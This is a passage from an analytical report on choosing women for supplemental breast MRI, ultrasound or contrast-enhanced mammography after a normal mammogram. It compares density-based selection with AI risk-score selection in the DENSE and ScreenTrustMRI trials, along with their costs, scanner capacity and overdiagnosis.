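The simplest plan would be to give a DWI scan to every woman whose mammogram the AI clears. In the AI-STREAM screening trial, Lunit's program cleared 23,010 women, of whom 15 had cancer. The example below applies two sensitivities to those women, the 45 percent that McDonald and colleagues measured and the 83.5 percent that the first radiologist achieved in Kim's study. It uses the 91 percent specificity from McDonald's study.

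| | 45% sensitivity | 83.5% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | about 7 | 12 to 13 |
| Women without cancer flagged | about 2,070 | about 2,070 |
| Scans for each cancer found | about 3,400 | about 1,840 |
| False alarms for each cancer found | about 310 | about 165 |

Even at the higher sensitivity, only about one in 166 flagged women would have cancer, compared with one in 12 of the women the AI flagged on mammograms in the same trial.

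These inputs come from different populations, so the example shows the scale of the problem but does not predict a result. The 15 cancers occurred among ordinary Korean women at screening, the 45 and 91 percent figures come from women with dense breasts and a raised risk, and the 83.5 percent figure comes from women who all had cancer. If specificity were 96 percent, roughly what the clinic in Shizuoka achieved, the false alarms would fall to about 920.

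The count of 15 cancers is probably too low because the trial's follow-up was short. Even if the 23,010 women had 45 cancers, DWI would find only one or two per 1,000 scans.

Radiologists also found 12 of the 15 cancers by reading the mammograms. In a clinic where a radiologist reads every mammogram, as Lunit's instructions require, only three of the known cancers would be left for MRI to find.

### Choosing women by breast density

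A clinic can find more cancers per scan by choosing women who are more likely to have a hidden one. For any woman, that chance is roughly

p × (1 − s)

where p is the chance that she has cancer and s is the sensitivity of mammography in breasts like hers. Dense tissue raises the first factor as well as the second. According to Li, Greuter and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography*, women with extremely dense breasts have about twice the average risk of breast cancer, and mammography finds 61 percent of their cancers, compared with 85.7 percent in almost entirely fatty breasts.

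Suppose a woman has a 6 in 1,000 chance of having breast cancer and a mammogram would show 86 percent of tumours. Her chance of having a cancer that the mammogram misses is about 0.8 in 1,000. If her risk were 12 in 1,000 and the mammogram would show only 61 percent of tumours, her chance of having a missed cancer would be 4.7 in 1,000, more than five times as high.

The Dutch DENSE trial tested selecting women for MRI by breast density, in 40,373 women with extremely dense breasts and negative mammograms. The review *Dense breasts and women's health* reports that MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. There were 2.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group offered MRI and 5.0 per 1,000 in the group offered only mammography. In the second round, two years later, the detection rate fell to 5.8 per 1,000 because the first scans had already found many of the tumours that had built up undetected.

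Only 59 percent of the women offered MRI in DENSE accepted, according to DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (2026). Interval cancers were more than 80 percent less common among women who had the scan than among those never offered one. This comparison is less reliable than the one between all women offered MRI and those never offered it, because women who accept an extra scan may differ from those who decline.

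Breast density is an imprecise way to choose who gets an MRI. About 8 percent of women at screening have extremely dense breasts (category D), but *Image quality of DWI at breast MRI* puts categories C and D together at about 40 percent. A small German study suggests that scanning only women in category D would miss many cancers. AuntMinnieEurope reported that radiologists in Mannheim scanned 200 women with dense breasts and negative mammograms, recalled eight and found four cancers. Three of the cancers were invasive, all in women with category C density. Four cancers are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 50 cancers per 1,000 women scanned.

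Some researchers want to look beyond women with dense breasts. Jones, Geach and colleagues (2025), in *FAST MRI*, describe a British trial of short MRI scans for women with average breast density who are attending their first screening mammogram.

### How a risk score can select a woman with no visible tumour

An AI program can estimate both factors, p and s, from the mammogram itself. This is a different task from the one Lunit's program performed in Kim's study, where it looked for signs of a tumour. AISmartDensity, a research tool from Stockholm, combines three neural networks, which Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, describe:

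- The risk network learned from images of women without cancer to tell those who would develop it within five years from those who stayed healthy.
- The masking network learned to rank normal mammograms by how hard radiologists found them to read.
- The cancer-signs network learned to separate mammograms with cancer from normal ones.

The researchers combined the third network's output with that of Lunit's program. A low Lunit score therefore makes a woman less likely to be selected but does not exclude her.

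The tool converts each network's output x to a standard scale,

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

and then adds the three values and adjusts for age. In an invented example, a woman scores 0.2 for signs of cancer, 1.3 for masking and 1.0 for risk. Leaving age aside, her total is 2.5, which exceeds the cut-off of 1.97. She would be offered MRI although her mammogram looks almost normal for signs of cancer, because a tumour is more likely than usual and would be hard to see.

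This also happened in the Stockholm trial, where 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found were in women whose masking or risk score was higher than their cancer-signs score.

Other evidence suggests that AI can detect signs of cancer risk in mammograms that radiologists have cleared. In a study of women with dense breasts reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), more than 19 per 1,000 of those flagged only by AI developed cancer within five years, a higher rate than among women cleared by both AI and radiologists. The researchers thought the AI might be responding to hidden tumours or to changes that come before cancer. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that risk scores also tend to rise from one screening to the next in women who later develop cancer and to stay stable in those who do not. A clinic could in principle use a rising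 score as another reason to offer MRI.

### The ScreenTrustMRI trial

The Stockholm researchers tested AISmartDensity in ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital. They enrolled women from April 2021 to April 2023 through the Swedish screening programme, which invites women aged 40 to 74 every two years. Women were eligible if radiologists had cleared their mammogram and their AI score was above the cut-off. The researchers excluded women with breast implants and those already under surveillance for a high risk of cancer.

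| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI scored the mammogram | 59,354 |
| Eligible, with a score above the cut-off | 4,103 (6.9%) |
| Received an invitation | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| Assigned to MRI | 663 |
| Had the MRI | 559 |
| Needed further tests after MRI | 95 |
| Had cancer | 36 |

The other 652 participants continued with ordinary screening. An error in processing images explains why 282 eligible women received no invitation.

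Salim and colleagues published the cancer yield in July 2024, before follow-up was complete. MRI found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans (95 percent confidence interval 46.8 to 88.1), almost four times the yield in DENSE. Of the 95 women who needed further tests, 36 had cancer, 35 had a benign biopsy, and 24 had no biopsy and were due for follow-up. So at most 59 of the 523 women without a confirmed cancer (11 percent) had a false alarm.

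Most of the cancers were invasive. Surgeons had removed 35 of them by the time of the report, and five of those were DCIS alone. The median tumour diameter was 13 millimetres. Three cancers had spread to the lymph nodes.

The AI chose a very different group from the one that density alone would have selected.

| Breast density | Women screened | Selected by the AI | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
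| A | 6,927 | 8 | 0.1% |
| B | 19,170 | 358 | 1.9% |
| C | 27,742 | 3,055 | 11.0% |
| D | 5,515 | 682 | 12.4% |

A clinic that offered MRI only to women in density category D would have invited more women than the 4,103 the AI selected, but would have left out 3,421 of those 4,103. The trial did not include a group selected by density, so the fourfold advantage over the DENSE trial comes from comparing trials in two countries with different women, scanners and radiologists.

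The researchers published the randomised results in the Lancet on 30 November 2026, during the annual RSNA conference, and also presented them there. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the main outcome was "early detection failure" within 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 in the group without MRI. At those rates, offering MRI to 47 women would prevent one such failure.

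The effect is large, but the two rates correspond to only about three women in the MRI group and 17 in the other. A rough 95 percent confidence interval from these counts would put the reduction between 40 and 95 percent.

The outcome also seems to favour MRI, because a large tumour appears to have counted as a failure if a later mammogram found it, but not if the extra MRI did. Three of the 36 cancers that the extra MRI found had reached the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 millimetres or more. If all of these had counted as failures, the MRI group would almost certainly have had more than three failures. Adding only the three cancers that had reached the lymph nodes would roughly double the MRI group's failure rate, which would still be well below the other group's.

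Interval cancers are less prone to this problem. MRI reduced them by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The DENSE figure presumably describes the women who had a scan, because it is larger than the difference of 2.5 per 1,000 between the two full groups.

The Swedish news report *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) also gives the failure rate among women the AI classed as low-risk, which was just under 3 per 1,000. That is about a ninth of the rate in high-risk women without MRI, so the score separates the two groups well. The low-risk women were not part of the randomised comparison.

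But the low-risk group is so much larger that most of the failures would still occur there. Gudmundsson reports 59,810 women scored and 4,555 at high risk, both slightly more than in the 2024 paper. At the reported rates, the high-risk women would have about 119 failures without MRI and the remaining 55,255 women about 160. Even a perfect scan for every high-risk woman would prevent only about 43 percent of these 279 failures. If a third of the high-risk women accepted MRI, as in the trial, and benefited as much as the participants did, it would prevent about 33.

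Salim and colleagues also raise a cheaper alternative, in which radiologists take a second look at every mammogram with a very high score. This might find a few of the cancers that MRI found, because some had left subtle signs on the mammogram that were visible in hindsight. They planned a separate study to test this.

ScreenTrustMRI took place at one hospital, with one make of mammography machine, and some of the researchers had developed the AI, AISmartDensity. In 2024 the senior researcher, Fredrik Strand, said in AuntMinnie's *AI increases breast MRI's cancer detection 4-fold* that the team was setting up a company to seek regulatory approval. AISmartDensity still had no approval for clinical use in December 2026.

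The 2024 paper confirms that the trial used contrast-enhanced MRI. Each examination took 12 minutes and included seven sets of images over the six minutes after the injection. The trial's results therefore support the method of selecting women but do not show that DWI would work as well. *Diagnostic value of diffusion-weighted imaging with synthetic b-values in breast tumors*, which compared the two techniques earlier, reported a sensitivity of 62.8 percent for DWI and 90 percent for contrast-enhanced MRI, although DWI had the higher specificity (86.3 against 65.7 percent). At that ratio of sensitivities, DWI would have found about 25 of the 36 cancers in Stockholm, or about 29 at the ratio from the first year of DWIST. Either number would mean at least 45 cancers per 1,000 scans, far above the rate for contrast-enhanced MRI in DENSE.

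### Ultrasound as the extra test

Ultrasound needs neither an injection nor an MRI scanner. A Korean team led by Su Min Ha compared adding ultrasound to mammography with adding AI (Lunit's program, version 1.1.7.1) in 5,707 women with dense breasts, 33 of whom had cancer. The counts below are calculated from the rates in AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammo AI falls short to ultrasound in screening dense breasts*.

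| | Mammography alone | Mammography with AI | Mammography with ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 19 of 33 | 20 of 33 | 32 of 33 |
| Sensitivity | 57.6% | 60.6% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.3% | 77.6% |
| False alarms | about 320 | about 270 | about 1,270 |

AI helped the radiologists find only one more cancer, though it spared about 50 women a false alarm. Ultrasound found 12 cancers that mammography with AI had missed, 11 of them at stage 0 or 1. But it also caused about 1,000 more false alarms, or 84 for each extra cancer.

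The 97 percent is probably too high, because a tumour that neither test showed was counted only if it was found later. One was found in a 56-year-old woman whose mammogram and ultrasound had both seemed normal. Nine months later she noticed a lump, which turned out to be an invasive lobular cancer. When the researchers ran the AI on her earlier mammogram, it gave the correct area a score of 97. Ultrasound and AI can therefore miss different cancers, so a clear ultrasound is not always a good reason to dismiss a high AI score.

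A randomised Japanese trial, J-START, gives stronger evidence that ultrasound can help. It enrolled women aged 40 to 49, whatever their breast density. According to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, adding ultrasound to mammography raised sensitivity from 77 percent to 91 percent and roughly halved the proportion of interval cancers.

MRI generally finds more cancers than ultrasound, and even DWI did so in DWIST. Ultrasound also takes a skilled person's time for every woman, and *Is molecular breast imaging suitable for use in UK breast cancer pathways?* cites an analysis in which handheld ultrasound was not cost-effective in Britain.

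Contrast-enhanced mammography is another alternative to MRI. A technologist injects an iodine-based agent and takes X-rays that show where it collects. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* describes BRAID, a British randomised trial that is comparing this method with short MRI scans and automated ultrasound in women aged 50 to 70 who have dense breasts and a negative mammogram. In interim results, contrast-enhanced mammography found about 19 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a rate similar to that of short MRI, according to *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics*. Contrast-enhanced mammography is quicker and cheaper than MRI, but it uses radiation, and some women cannot have the iodine agent because of an allergy or poor kidney function.

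### Cost and scanner time

The scanning cost of finding one cancer is the price of a scan divided by the number of cancers found per scan. Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. The table uses that ratio to show the cost per cancer found for each way of choosing women to scan, in multiples of the price of one mammogram.

| Examination | Share of screened women eligible | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Cost per cancer |
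|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mammography in Sweden | 100% | about 5 | 200 |
| DWI after any negative AI reading | 94% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 18,400 to 34,100 |
| MRI for extremely dense breasts (DENSE) | about 8% | 16.5 | 606 |
| MRI for a high AI score (ScreenTrustMRI) | about 7% | 64.4 | 155 |

The figures for DWI exaggerate its disadvantage because they come from the worked example, which has few cancers. DWI might also cost less than ten mammograms, since it needs no contrast agent. But the figures would have to improve more than thirtyfold to match even DENSE.

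Dutch prices are more favorable to MRI. Li and colleagues put the cost of a mammogram at €81, a full MRI at €334 and an abbreviated MRI at €223. At €223 each, scanning all 23,010 women in the worked example would cost €5.1 million, or between €410,000 and €760,000 for each cancer found, not counting any further tests.

A hospital can scan two women an hour with the full protocol and three or four with an abbreviated one. A scanner used only for this, 2,000 hours a year, could handle 6,000 to 8,000 abbreviated examinations. If everyone accepted, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would need about one scanner to offer abbreviated MRI to the 7 percent with the highest AI scores, five to seven for women in density categories C and D, and 12 to 16 for all women with a negative AI reading. Hospitals would also need staff to run the scanners and radiologists to read the images, and Salim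 and colleagues report a shortage of qualified MRI staff.

Shorter scans appear to lose little accuracy. *Abbreviated MRI Protocols in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* describes a re-reading of DENSE images in which sensitivity was 84.3 percent with the abbreviated protocol and 85.9 percent with the full one, with no significant difference. The Dutch DENSE-2 trial, which began in late 2024, is testing abbreviated MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography in screening, but its results are several years away.

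Li and colleagues used a computer model to estimate the lifetime effects of these methods in women with extremely dense breasts. They all would reduce interval cancers by 38 to 47 percent and breast cancer deaths by 12 to 14 percent, compared with mammography every two years.

| Screening every two years | Extra cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|
| Contrast-enhanced mammography alone | €13,400 |
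| Abbreviated MRI alone | €17,600 |
| Mammography and contrast-enhanced mammography | €19,600 |
| Mammography and abbreviated MRI | €24,700 |
| Mammography and full MRI | €34,400 |

The researchers used €20,000 as the limit for good value. Adding MRI to mammography exceeded that limit, but replacing mammography with abbreviated MRI did not. Moving from contrast-enhanced mammography to abbreviated MRI would also exceed it, at €49,400 for each additional year of life. The ranking depends heavily on the sensitivity of contrast-enhanced mammography, which the researchers took from one small study, with a confidence interval of 42.1 to 99.6 percent. They did not model selection by AI, which could make MRI better value by finding more cancers per scan.

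### False alarms and overdiagnosis

*Dense breasts and women's health* cites a meta-analysis in which MRI raised the recall rate from 3 to 9.5 percent and the biopsy rate from 3 to 6 percent.

Overdiagnosis is harder to measure than false alarms, but the gap between the number of cancers MRI finds and the number of later cancers it prevents sets an upper limit on it. In DENSE, MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans and prevented about four interval cancers per 1,000. In ScreenTrustMRI, it found cancer in 54 of every 1,000 women assigned to it, while 26 per 1,000 in the other group had an early detection failure. Many of the remaining cancers would have been found at the next mammogram while still small, and others some years later, but an unknown share would never have caused symptoms.

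The same uncertainty affects an estimate in the 2024 paper. Salim and colleagues calculated that a screening population large enough to yield 559 high-risk women would have 57 cancers by the end of the next screening round. Because MRI found 36 cancers, they concluded that MRI could detect 63 percent of future cancers in advance. That is true only if all 36 would have been diagnosed by the end of that round.

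A study in JAMA Network Open gives some reason for caution. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports that, in the study, MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but so could too few advanced cancers or too short a follow-up. Li's model can't settle the question because it includes only invasive cancers and so leaves out any overdiagnosis of DCIS.

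### Guidelines and the dispute over wider MRI

Guidelines already support MRI for some women with normal mammograms, but eligibility depends on breast density or personal risk. In 2022 EUSOBI recommended MRI for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts, at least every four years and preferably every two to three. The American College of Radiology lists full and abbreviated MRI as options for some women with dense breasts, depending on their risk. Britain's National Health Service offers yearly MRI only to women whose lifetime risk of breast cancer exceeds 30 percent, according to *Acceptance, experience, and feedback for supplemental screening in dense breasts*. As of 2024, no national programme offered women MRI for density alone, mainly because of its cost.

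Supporters of wider MRI can point to two randomised trials in which it reduced interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. They can also argue that waiting for data on deaths would take a decade or more, while women continued to develop cancers that a scan could have shown. ScreenTrustMRI strengthens their case by showing that a hospital can get much of the benefit of MRI by scanning about one woman in 14.

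The main objection is that neither trial has shown fewer deaths from breast cancer. Li's model predicts fewer by assuming that women whose tumours are smaller at diagnosis live longer, which is part of what a trial would need to establish. Strand's team accepts that longer follow-up and research on cost-effectiveness are needed. Money and staff are also limited, and a health service might prevent more deaths by persuading more women to attend ordinary screening, which only 65.3 percent do in the Netherlands.
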